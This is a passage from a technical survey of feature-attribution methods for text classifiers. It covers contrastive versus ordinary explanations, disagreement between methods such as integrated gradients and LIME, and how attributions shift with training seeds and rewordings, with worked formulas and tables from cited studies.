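Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two labels, LRP already accounts for the only alternative. The two-label derivation in the previous section gives a reason that isn't specific to LRP. Training tends to make the margin about twice the fact's logit, so any method that scales with its target score will rank the words the same way for both targets. The near-perfect match also suggests that the fine-tuned RoBERTa met the conditions of that derivation, which was not guaranteed.

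With more than two labels, some similarity is still built in, because the fact's logit is part of both target scores. For integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP, the contrastive attribution is the fact's attribution minus the foil's. Suppose that these two vary equally widely across the tokens of a text, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

correlation between ordinary and contrastive attribution = √((1 − r) ÷ 2)

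| r, fact's attribution with foil's | Ordinary with contrastive |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

So even if the evidence for the foil is unrelated to the evidence for the fact, the two explanations have a correlation of 0.71. The average-contrast argument implies a slightly higher value. If the logits always sum to zero and all pairs of labels are equally similar, r is −1 ÷ (K − 1) for K labels, so the expected correlation is 0.79 for the five occupations and 0.76 for the eight animal classes.

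GPT-2's figures are close to these values, though the comparison is rough because the formula is for correlations between scores and Eberle and colleagues report correlations between ranks. They conclude from their table that the two kinds of explanation do not differ as such. The GPT-2 results hardly support this, since labels with no special relation to each other would also give a correlation of about 0.75.

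RoBERTa's correlations are clearly higher than the formula predicts. This may be because the foil's attributions are smaller than the fact's. If they vary half as widely as the fact's and are unrelated to them, the correlation is 0.89. In the extreme case, every word that raises the fact's logit lowers all the other logits by equal amounts. The contrast with any foil is then the fact's attribution multiplied by a constant, so naming the foil adds no information.

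A classifier that is sure of its answer may come close to this extreme. That would explain why Eberle and colleagues found that the two explanations were more alike when the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels was larger, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa with LRP. When the gap is small, many words probably support both labels, and these words lose credit when the runner-up becomes the foil. The choice of target score therefore matters most when the gap is small, which is also when people have the most reason to ask about the other label.

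The rank correlation can also be high when the top words differ. If the five highest-ranked tokens in a 72-token biography are swapped with those ranked sixth to tenth, the top-five overlap drops to 0, but the rank correlation is still 0.996. The large RoBERTa had the highest correlation on BIOS, yet in one nurse's biography its highest-scoring word was "worked" without a foil and "abortion" with one. Eberle and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows that such changes happen but not how often. They do not report how many top words the two explanations share for BIOS or the animals, so it is unclear from the study whether a reader would see the same words highlighted in tasks with several labels.

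### Why does T5 differ most?

T5 was not a worse classifier. It labelled 89% to 90% of the BIOS biographies correctly, compared with 87% to 89% for RoBERTa.

A more likely reason is that T5 chooses its answer from a whole vocabulary instead of five labels. Anything in the text that suggests a medical occupation raises the scores of both "dentist" and "surgeon". An explanation of the dentist logit includes this shared support, but it cancels out in the margin. In the formula, T5's BIOS correlations of 0.38 to 0.62 correspond to an r of about 0.7 to 0.2, so the evidence for the fact and the foil would overlap. RoBERTa's figures imply either a negative r or a foil with small attributions.

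The same thing happens in next-word prediction, as in Yin and Neubig's "barking" example, and Eberle and colleagues also make this connection. They measured how evenly each kind of explanation spreads its scores over the words and found a notable difference only for T5. They conclude that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for models that generate text.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output layer, because T5 also differs from the other two models in its architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning algorithm. GPT-2 had a classification layer like RoBERTa's, yet its correlation was still well below RoBERTa's. Model size had no consistent effect either. The largest T5 had the highest correlation of the three T5 models on BIOS and the lowest on the animals.

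An easy test would be to subtract the average of the five label tokens' logits from each of them before computing the attributions. This removes whatever raises all the labels together and leaves their margins unchanged. If T5's correlations then rose to GPT-2's level, shared support would be the cause of the difference between the two models. Eberle and colleagues do not report such a test.

### The words that people mark

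The philosophical case for contrastive explanations depends on a claim about people, which Eberle and colleagues tested directly. They had annotators recruited online mark words in 100 of the medical biographies. One setting asked why the person is described as, say, a surgeon, and the other asked why as a surgeon rather than a physician.

They marked 4 words on average with a foil and 8 without one. In a biography of a head and neck surgeon, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" (the medical name for that specialty) only when there was no foil. A medical degree is a cause that both outcomes share, since physicians have one too.

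Part of the difference may come from the instructions. Annotators in both settings had to mark every word that answered the question. With a foil, the guidelines also told them to leave out any word that pointed to the other occupation and to imagine persuading someone that the person was not in it. These annotators had also passed a trial round in which the researchers dropped people whose choices agreed poorly with the others'. The study therefore shows what careful annotators do when asked for a contrast, and may overstate how much a foil changes people's explanations outside the experiment.

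Kappa between the two settings ranged from 0.4 for the hardest occupation to 0.73 for the easiest, about the same as between annotators within one setting. Eberle and colleagues take this to mean that a foil does not necessarily change which words people choose, though it makes them more selective. But the two lists differ in length, which limits how high kappa can be. If people marked 8 words of a 72-token biography without a foil, and 4 of those same 8 with a foil, kappa would be only 0.64. The results are therefore roughly what we would see if a foil made people drop half their words, much as the theory of contrastive explanation predicts.

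The study's main conclusion is that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that people who see no foil do not behave as if they had been given this particular one. They may still have had a broader contrast in mind. For example, "medical degree" does not separate surgeons from physicians, but it does separate both from most other people.

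Agreement depended more on the occupation than on the foil. It was highest for dentists and lowest for physicians, whose biographies often lack a telltale word. "Medical" or "medicine" appeared in only half of these biographies, and annotators marked the words 60% to 70% of the time when they appeared. The models also classified physicians less accurately than dentists. The best RoBERTa model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for physicians and 0.98 for dentists.

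Eberle and colleagues then compared the models' words with the people's, using LRP on the base version of each model. Over all occupations, explanations with and without a foil matched human choices about equally well, whichever question the people had answered, and kappa differed by at most 0.06. Contrastive attributions are thus no more plausible on this task, although the test could have missed a modest advantage because it reduces each attribution to a short list of top words. This discards the signs and sizes of the scores, which a foil changes most.

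SST-2 has a second human measure, from an earlier experiment that tracked people's eyes as they read film reviews. Model explanations agreed better with the words people marked (kappa 0.46) than with the words they looked at (0.26). The two human measures agreed with each other at 0.31. Eberle and colleagues stress that people mark words afterwards to justify their answer, so the marked words may not reflect how they reached it. Gaze comes earlier in the process, but people also look at words for reasons unrelated to the label.

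### Attributions and edits

A contrastive edit could pick out different words than an attribution does, even when there are only two labels. The most direct comparison, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), uses tabular data instead of text. It compares two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), with two methods that change an input until the prediction changes.

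They trace the disagreement to two meanings of "important". A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the prediction whatever happens to the other features. Edit-based methods search for necessary features, while they say LIME and SHAP tend to pick out sufficient ones.

One of their examples is a model that answers yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 0.55. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give x₁ 0.45 and x₂ 0.10, so x₁ looks more than four times as important. But the sum is so close to the threshold that lowering either feature alone can change the answer to no. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 is enough, and so is lowering x₁ to 0.88.

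To compare the methods on real data, Mothilal and colleagues generated up to eight edits per input and scored each feature by how often the edits changed it. They then averaged the scores over 200 inputs:

- On a loan dataset with 8 features, edits and attributions correlated well. One feature, the grade that the lender had already given the loan, dominated every method's ranking.
- On an income dataset, also with 8 features, the correlation fell as they generated more edits per input.
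- On a credit dataset with 20 features, the correlation between attributions and DiCE, one of the two editing methods, stayed below 0.25 and sometimes became negative. DiCE's two most important features were the ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

The task for one hospital dataset, with 222 features, was to predict which emergency patients would be admitted. LIME ranked demographic details low, but DiCE ranked them higher because changing them could change the prediction. An auditor who used only LIME might therefore have judged the model fair.

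Some of this disagreement comes from the editing methods. DiCE looks for edits that differ from one another, so it tends to change features that a single best edit would leave alone. On the credit data, the other method, which has no such rule, matched LIME and SHAP better than DiCE did. Mothilal and colleagues also report that changing any one of the top three features rarely changed a credit prediction, while changing the features outside the top three nearly always did. This compares one feature with seventeen, so it does not show that the attributions ranked the wrong features first.

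Mothilal and colleagues expect agreement to fall as features are added, which would mean lower agreement on texts with hundreds of tokens. But three benchmark datasets are too few to separate the effect of the number of features from that of other differences between the datasets. Text also differs from tabular data in two ways that affect agreement in opposite directions. An edit can insert a new word, such as the "virtual" that moved a news item to technology, which no attribution of the original text can credit. But MiCE and CAT use gradients or attributions to decide where to edit, so some overlap is inevitable. The tabular results are good evidence that the two kinds of explanation can disagree, but a poor guide to how much they disagree on text.

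### Contrasts on language-model failures

Most of this evidence concerns small classifiers. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used the margin to study mistakes by Qwen3, a family of open language models. They collected 926 failures of models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which cover following instructions, using software tools as an agent, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and used it as the fact. The foil was a token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used a version of LRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words of the prompt and the answer so far.

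In one case the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after a few words. With the comma as the fact and "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should count strongly against the comma. It did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one. Giving too little weight to the words that mattered was the most common kind of failure on all four benchmarks.

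The method could be applied only to failures with a usable pair of tokens, which made up 41% of failures in mathematics and between 17% and 21% on the other three benchmarks. The main obstacle was finding a foil. In about two thirds of the instruction-following and agent failures, no single replacement token corrected the answer. A classifier has a ready list of foils, but a long answer may go wrong in ways that no single token can fix.

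Among the usable cases, attribution over the input tokens explained most failures on every benchmark except mathematics, where many stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. An appendix covers 57 cases from three benchmarks, and input attribution alone was enough for 34 of them (60%). The paper's own percentages imply more than twice as many cases, so the 60% is approximate. If it holds generally, the contrast was informative for about one in eight of all the failures collected.

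"Informative" here means that the annotators could see a reason for the failure in the scores, which was a matter of judgement. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases and about half of the mathematics and programming cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of the programming cases.

Tan and colleagues did not repeat the analysis without a foil, so we can't tell from their study how much the contrast contributed. They did try three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed in the top ten, so changing the foil replaced about a quarter of the words a reader would notice. This is one of the few published figures on top words rather than whole rankings, but it comes from a tiny sample.

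### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run integrated gradients both with and without a foil across several text-classification tasks, though several come close. Bastings and colleagues tested eight configurations of integrated gradients on text, none of them with a foil. Han and colleagues compared their contrastive method for text classifiers with eleven others but left out integrated gradients. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti and colleagues, 2025) extended contrastive attribution to speech translation, to find the parts of a recording that lead a model to choose one grammatical gender over the other.

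The closest study, *Contrastive Concept Importance*, uses images. It applies integrated gradients to the margin and also splits the result into each logit's contribution. When the foil for a beagle was the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with it, several important concepts raised both logits, so their contributions partly cancelled. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a less similar dog, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle. This fits the finding that the two kinds of explanation differ most when the runner-up is close. But the concepts come from the network's second-to-last layer, after which little more than a weighted sum remains. On a weighted sum, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, so the result doesn't show what effect the integration path would have in a whole language model.

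For a text classifier with two labels and an ordinary classification layer, the two kinds of explanation will probably pick out nearly the same words. If the two rows of output weights are near opposites, then when one logit rises, the other falls by nearly the same amount. This holds at every point on the integration path, not only at the real text, where LRP and gradient times input were computed. Anyone can check this for a particular model by adding the two rows, whose sum should be near zero.

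With more labels, the formula above also applies to integrated gradients, but r may differ from its value for the methods that Eberle and colleagues used. Integrated gradients includes gradients from near the baseline, where the input contains little evidence and the labels may compete differently, so we can't assume that RoBERTa's correlation of 0.9 holds for it. The results for five occupations are also weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of closely related labels, where Eberle and colleagues expect that the results could differ.

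The experiment would take little compute, because five attributions per medical biography, one for each label, cover every foil. Testing whether the two explanations pick out the same words would require counting how many top words they share and how many change sign, separately for confident predictions and close calls.

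## How much does an explanation change with the method, the training run or the wording?

The comparisons in the previous section changed only the target score. Even with that score fixed, the attribution can change if an analyst switches methods, retrains the classifier or rewords the text. Switching methods can change it a great deal. On small BERT-style classifiers, the word rankings from integrated gradients and most other popular methods agree only slightly more than expected by chance.

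Krishna and colleagues call conflicts between methods the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either settled such conflicts with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

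### Changing the method

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared integrated gradients on text with LIME, DeepLIFT and two methods that approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT). They trained DistilBERT and a bidirectional LSTM three times each on five datasets: IMDb and SST-2 (film reviews), MultiNLI and SNLI (sentence pairs), and Quora (pairs of possible duplicate questions). They explained 500 texts per trained model, with padding as the baseline.

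They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of all token pairs in a text that two attributions rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table shows the average tau between integrated gradients and each of the other methods.

| Model | Compared with | IMDb | SST-2 | MultiNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | LIME | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
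| DistilBERT | DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| DistilBERT | Deep-SHAP | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| LSTM | DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| LSTM | Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

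On DistilBERT, integrated gradients and LIME put between 55% and 64% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Only Grad-SHAP comes close to integrated gradients, as expected, since it uses the same calculation.

The LSTM's higher figures may reflect how little the words interact in its score. If a score is a plain weighted sum of the words, as in the first "dental surgery" table, integrated gradients, gradient times input, deletion and Shapley values all give the same attributions. They differ only when words interact or an approximation is poor. A one-layer LSTM may come close to adding up the positive and negative words of a film review, while DistilBERT mixes the words through six layers. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the lower figures on sentence pairs, where the label depends on comparing words across two sentences.

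Krishna and colleagues found similar conflicts among the top words. They trained an LSTM on AG News and compared six methods on the 11 highest-ranked words, a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 places held the same word in both lists. This measure is very strict, because if one method put a new word first and otherwise kept the other method's order, the lists would share 10 of their 11 words but no place would match. Plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words regardless of order, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Integrated gradients correlated less with the other gradient methods than those methods did with one another, but more than it did with LIME or KernelSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values.

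### Different questions or wrong answers?

Two methods can disagree completely and both be right. Suppose a review contains the words "superb", "excellent" and "pleasant", and a classifier computes

positive logit = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the presence of the three words. Either "superb" or "excellent" is enough to add a full point, and having both adds nothing more.

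| Method | superb | excellent | pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Deletion ranks "pleasant" highest and integrated gradients ranks it lowest. Deletion shows the effect of removing one word, and removing "superb" has no effect because "excellent" remains. Integrated gradients shows how the words together raised the logit from its value for an empty text. Methods can also disagree because one explains a logit and another explains a probability, as happened with the scores of "surgery" in the earlier three-label example.

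Differences in what the methods measure don't explain all of their disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate Shapley values, but the tau between them on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18, so at least one of them must have been a poor approximation.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the measure, because a correlation over all tokens can be low even when the top words match. If two methods ranked the same five words at the top in the same order, and all the others at random, their expected tau would be 0.38 for a text of 24 tokens, 0.13 for a biography of 72 and 0.04 for a review of 240, the longest that Neely and colleagues kept. The value of 0.11 between integrated gradients and LIME on IMDb is therefore compatible with anything from almost no agreement to full agreement on the words a reader would notice. The texts in SST-2 are single sentences, so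 length is a much weaker explanation for the value of 0.05 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

Neely and colleagues make a similar point with a review that calls a film "about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Every method except integrated gradients highlighted the word "technically" at the start of the sentence, but the average tau between methods was 0.01. They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations, which use the model's attention weights to measure importance, by their rank correlation with other methods. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, although this would select for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

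### Which words do the methods prefer?

Methods that disagree about single words may still select the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using DistilBERT and a version of SNLI in which people had marked the important words. They compared the four highest-scoring tokens from each of six methods, because people had marked about four words per text.

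The methods selected different kinds of tokens. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", plain gradients selected the noun in 99% of cases. Gradient times input selected "the" in almost half of those cases. Punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and gradient times input. Most texts in this task end both sentences with a full stop, so the full stop is unlikely to be evidence for a label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may locate the right part of a sentence but miss the exact word.

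Kamp and colleagues then compared methods by phrase, counting a phrase as selected if a method picked any token in it. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means that two selections share nothing and 1 means they are identical. But a text has fewer phrases than tokens, so selections of phrases also overlap more by chance. They estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, assuming four selected tokens, but the selections behind the 0.61 and 0.69 were longer. When they shuffled each method's scores and selected tokens by the same rule, chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement was therefore about 0.03 above chance in both cases, so switching to phrases doesn't resolve much of the disagreement.

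The same shuffling test led Kamp and colleagues to call integrated gradients unreliable, because it often failed to agree with other methods more than with a shuffled copy of itself. Its agreement with the others was 0.58 to 0.59 for tokens, against 0.60 for the shuffled copy. Three details weaken this result:

- The selection rule picked 7.3 tokens per text for integrated gradients but only 4.5 for one of the SHAP methods. The shuffled copy was as long as the original, and two long lists overlap more by chance than a long and a short one.
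- A stricter rule, which compared each score with the average of the positive scores only, cut the selection to 3.5 tokens. Agreement with other methods was then 0.55 to 0.58, against 0.55 for the shuffled copy.
- The version that failed was apparently the average gradient alone. Kamp and colleagues also tested the average gradient multiplied by the input, which is closer to the full formula. Under the stricter rule, this version reached 0.57 to 0.65, against 0.55 by chance.

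Even at an agreement of 0.58, two selections of equal length share only about 28% of their tokens. Integrated gradients performed at or slightly above chance in these tests.

Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness, reasoning that a finding is more credible when different methods confirm it. This requires the methods to be independent. Grad-SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients, so adding it to their six methods would have increased agreement with integrated gradients without making integrated gradients any more faithful.

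Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases in explanations of texts that contain nothing to explain. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on 8,000 of these sequences with ten random seeds each. Because the labels were random, the classifiers did no better than chance. For every test sequence, they recorded which token got the highest score. Over 1,000 sequences, an unbiased method should give the highest score to every position and every kind of token about equally often.

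They measured bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the actual picks and an even spread. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table gives averages over their three artificial datasets for four of the six methods.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
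| Integrated gradients, average gradient only | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average but more bias towards particular tokens. Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most settings. On the strings of full stops and commas, they strongly favoured the start of the sequence.

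The classifier may also contribute to these preferences. Even a classifier that has learned nothing useful computes some function of its input, and that function may respond more to the first token than to the tenth. The researchers acknowledge that their measure combines the biases of model and method. But methods applied to the same classifier had different preferences, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. A low score doesn't guarantee that a method is good, since a random number generator would score close to 0.

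In a second experiment, the texts contained a difference that the classifiers could learn. Each text had three sentences that all expressed a cause or three that did not, and every trio appeared in all six orders. If one sentence held the strongest signal, the top token should therefore fall equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last. On the causal texts, integrated gradients showed the most position bias of any method for BERT, despite its good results on the artificial data. For ModernBERT, it highlighted causal verbs such as "made" and "changed", but also punctuation and topic words such as "climate".

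### Changing the training run

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can change its explanations even when its predictions stay the same. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) measures this for BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on SST-2, IMDB, BIOS and a set of financial headlines. The researchers trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained network. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts.

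For texts with the same predicted label, the researchers compared the top 25% of tokens using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. In one sentence from SST-2, the top tokens under plain gradients were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one training run, and "heart", "at", "yarn", "suspense" and the two pieces of "deftly" for the other. The lists share two of the ten distinct tokens, so the similarity is 20%, although both classifiers classified the sentence as positive.

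They also compared each trained classifier with a version whose top layers had random values. The table shows averages over the four models and four datasets.

| Method | Two training runs | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

A Jaccard similarity of 56% means that two lists of equal length share about 72% of their tokens. Random lists would share 25%, which gives a similarity of 14%. Most of the top words from integrated gradients therefore stayed on the list after retraining, but more than a quarter did not. The results ranged from 35% for RoBERTa on the financial headlines to 82% for the smaller BERT on IMDB.

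The paper presents the first comparison as a test of implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with equal outputs must get equal attributions. The axiom applies only if the outputs are equal for every possible input. Two classifiers that agree on the labels of most test texts can still have different logits and respond differently to the intermediate inputs on the integration path. They may also rely on different words, such as "superb" in one run and "excellent" in the other, in which case faithful attributions should differ. The paper names this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of the differing attributions.

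The second column is less damaging than it looks. An explanation of a trained model should hardly resemble an explanation of a fully untrained one, but the "untrained" model here kept much of what the trained model had learned. It had the same encoder, the part that turns text into a summary, and random values only in the layers above it. The scoring also makes similarity more likely, because the researchers reduced each token's list of attributions to its length as a vector, which discards the sign. A word that counts for one label in the trained model and against it in the random one can get the same score in both. They chose this scoring because the alternative, multiplying by the embedding and summing, did worse in their deletion tests. We can therefore learn little from these results about the signed attributions that satisfy completeness.

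The artificial data of Kamp and colleagues also show the effect of the seed. Across ten runs, the average distance between two runs' distributions of top positions was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. On the causal texts, where the classifiers had learned the task, it was between 0.03 and 0.15, and LIME varied least between runs. The distance was smaller there partly because it was calculated over three sentence places instead of 20 token positions. The distances compare distributions over the whole test set, so two runs could pick different words in every text and still have a distance of 0.

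An analyst can get a steadier explanation by averaging the attributions from several training runs. For integrated gradients, linearity makes this average equal to the attribution of the classifiers' averaged logits, provided each run uses the same kind of baseline. However, the result explains the ensemble and may be wrong about the single classifier that a company has deployed.

### Changing the wording

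How much a rewording matters depends on who chooses it. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, built a search for the most harmful rewordings. The search has two steps:

1. Set each word's embedding to zero in turn, and rank the words by how much this changes the attribution.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked word, have a language model suggest 15 replacements. Keep the one that changes the attribution most without changing the predicted label, then go on to the next word.

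Rewording a text can substantially change its attributions while the predicted label stays the same. One study searched for such rewordings on six kinds of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa, and three kinds of explanation: plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights. In one example, the search changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The classifier remained 95% sure that the review was negative, but the correlation between the two attributions was −0.05.

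Some of these changes are not faults in the explanation. In a news item about American football, the search replaced "week" with "playoffs" and "streak" with "steelers", the name of a team. The software that compares meanings scored the new version 0.97 out of 1 for similarity, but a reader would notice the difference. The label was still sports, but a classifier might well base it on "playoffs" in the new text. Even a true synonym has a different embedding from the original word, so the classifier may use it differently.

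Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested the effect of ordinary noise rather than deliberately searching for edits that change the explanation. They altered texts from SST-2, AG News and IMDB by introducing typos, deleting or shuffling words, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, then checked whether the most important word had changed. Their explanation method was deletion, which scores a word by how much the predicted label's probability drops when the word is removed. The study didn't test integrated gradients, so its figures don't show how stable that method is.

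They compared BERT and RoBERTa with four 2024 language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the top word changed.

| Alteration | BERT and RoBERTa | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or translation and back | about 3% | about 2% |
| Average over all alterations | 47% | 12.5% |

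Changes of label do not explain the instability, because the rate for BERT was still 47% when Zhang and colleagues counted only texts whose label had stayed the same. But deleting words must sometimes change the top word. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so on average the top word itself would be deleted in up to about 12% of cases. Deleting a redundant word can also make another word matter. Without "superb", the classifier in the earlier example depends on "excellent", whose score rises from 0 to 1, so a faithful explanation has to change.

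The language models' advantage may be partly an artefact of how the study handled ties. When several words had the same importance, Zhang and colleagues chose the first. If a model is so certain that deleting any single word does not measurably change its probability, every word has an importance of zero. The first word is then chosen both before and after the alteration, which counts as a stable explanation. Counting only texts whose label stayed the same does not remove such ties. The language models are also far larger than BERT and labelled texts by following a prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

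The low rates for synonyms and translation seem to conflict with the results of Ivankay and colleagues. One reason is that a typical rewording changes an explanation less than the worst one does. An analyst needs the average to judge whether explanations survive everyday edits, and the worst case if they expect someone to tamper with the text. The two studies also used different explanation methods, and Zhang and colleagues looked only at top words, while Ivankay and colleagues used correlations over all words. The 3% result is worth repeating with integrated gradients, because it is surprising that translating a whole text would disturb the top word so much less than shuffling a few neighbouring words.

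### Does a foil make an explanation steadier?

None of these experiments used a foil, so they leave open whether contrastive attributions are more stable than ordinary ones. The algebra shows what the answer depends on. Let A be a word's attribution for the fact's logit and B its attribution for the foil's, and suppose both vary from one training run to the next. The contrastive attribution is A − B, and its variance is

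Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to rise and fall together. If both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3, the variance of the contrast is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2, half that of the ordinary attribution. If the covariance is −1 instead, the variance of the contrast is 4 + 4 − 2 × (−1) = 10, two and a half times that of the ordinary attribution. When the two variances are equal, the contrast varies less than the ordinary attribution only if the correlation between A and B across runs is above 0.5.

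Some of the variation between training runs is probably shared by all logits, because training does not penalise a shift that affects them equally. The shift may therefore differ from run to run. Such a difference changes a word's attribution by the same amount for every logit, so it cancels when two logits are contrasted.

Other variation is not shared between labels. Each label's row of output weights starts training from its own random values, which pushes the covariance towards zero. With two labels, A and B tend to be near opposites, so the variance of the contrast is about four times that of A or B alone. The scores also double, so the ranking of the words stays the same and the larger variance does no harm.

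The two-label case shows that variance alone is not the right measure. A reader cares whether the noise is large enough to reorder the words, which also depends on how far apart their scores are. Let ρ be the correlation between the fact's and the foil's noise across training runs, and let r be the correlation between their average attributions across the words of a text. If the two labels have equal noise and equally spread scores, then naming a foil multiplies the variance of the noise by 2(1 − ρ) and the variance of the scores across words by 2(1 − r). Relative to the scores, the noise therefore changes by a factor of

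(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − r)

A foil makes the ranking more stable only if the labels share more of their noise than of their evidence. In the example with a covariance of 3, ρ is 0.75. If r is 0.5, the factor is 0.5 and the foil helps. If r is 0.9, as it might be for two very similar occupations, the factor is 2.5. The foil then makes the ranking less stable, even though it lowers the variance of each word's score. The closest foils are often the most interesting, but they also cancel the most evidence.

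Anyone who has trained a classifier with several seeds could test, with little extra computation, whether contrastive explanations vary more or less between runs than ordinary ones. They would compute one attribution per label for each run, then subtract one label's attribution from another's to get each contrast. They could then compare how much the top words overlap between runs, with and without a foil.

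The usual foil is the runner-up label, and this choice can add instability. A new seed or a small rewording may change the runner-up from surgeon to nurse. In the three-label example, the score of "surgery" would then jump from −1 to 3 because the foil had changed. An analyst comparing explanations across runs should therefore fix the foil by name.

### When several edits work

The same model, text and foil can produce different contrastive edits, because more than one small edit may change the label to the foil. Suppose a classifier scores a biography 1 point higher for dentist than for surgeon. "Dental" contributes 2 to this margin, "teeth" contributes 1.5 and "operating" contributes −2.5, with no interaction between them. Deleting "dental" lowers the margin to −1, and deleting "teeth" lowers it to −0.5. Each deletion changes the label to surgeon on its own, so both are minimal edits. A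 reader who saw only the deletion of "dental" might conclude that "teeth" did not matter.

The number of candidate edits grows quickly with the number of tokens changed. A biography of 72 tokens allows 72 single deletions and 2,556 deletions of two tokens, before counting replacements and insertions. More of these edits will change the prediction when the classifier's margin is small, so close calls tend to have the most alternative edits. Running MiCE a second time, for example, could produce a different edit.

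Disagreement between contrastive edits is less troubling than disagreement between attributions. An edit is meant to show only that one change would have been enough to change the prediction, and two different edits can both do that. Anyone can check each edit by running the classifier on the edited text, but there is no such direct check when integrated gradients and LIME rank the word "technically" differently. Readers may mistake a single edit for a complete list of what mattered, and showing several edits side by side reduces that risk.

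An analyst can run the same check across training runs by taking an edit found for one classifier and trying it on ten retrained versions. If the edit changes the label in nine of them, that suggests classifiers reliably learn the pattern from the training data. An edit that works only on the original may depend on that run's random seed.

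## Which explanations are true to the model?

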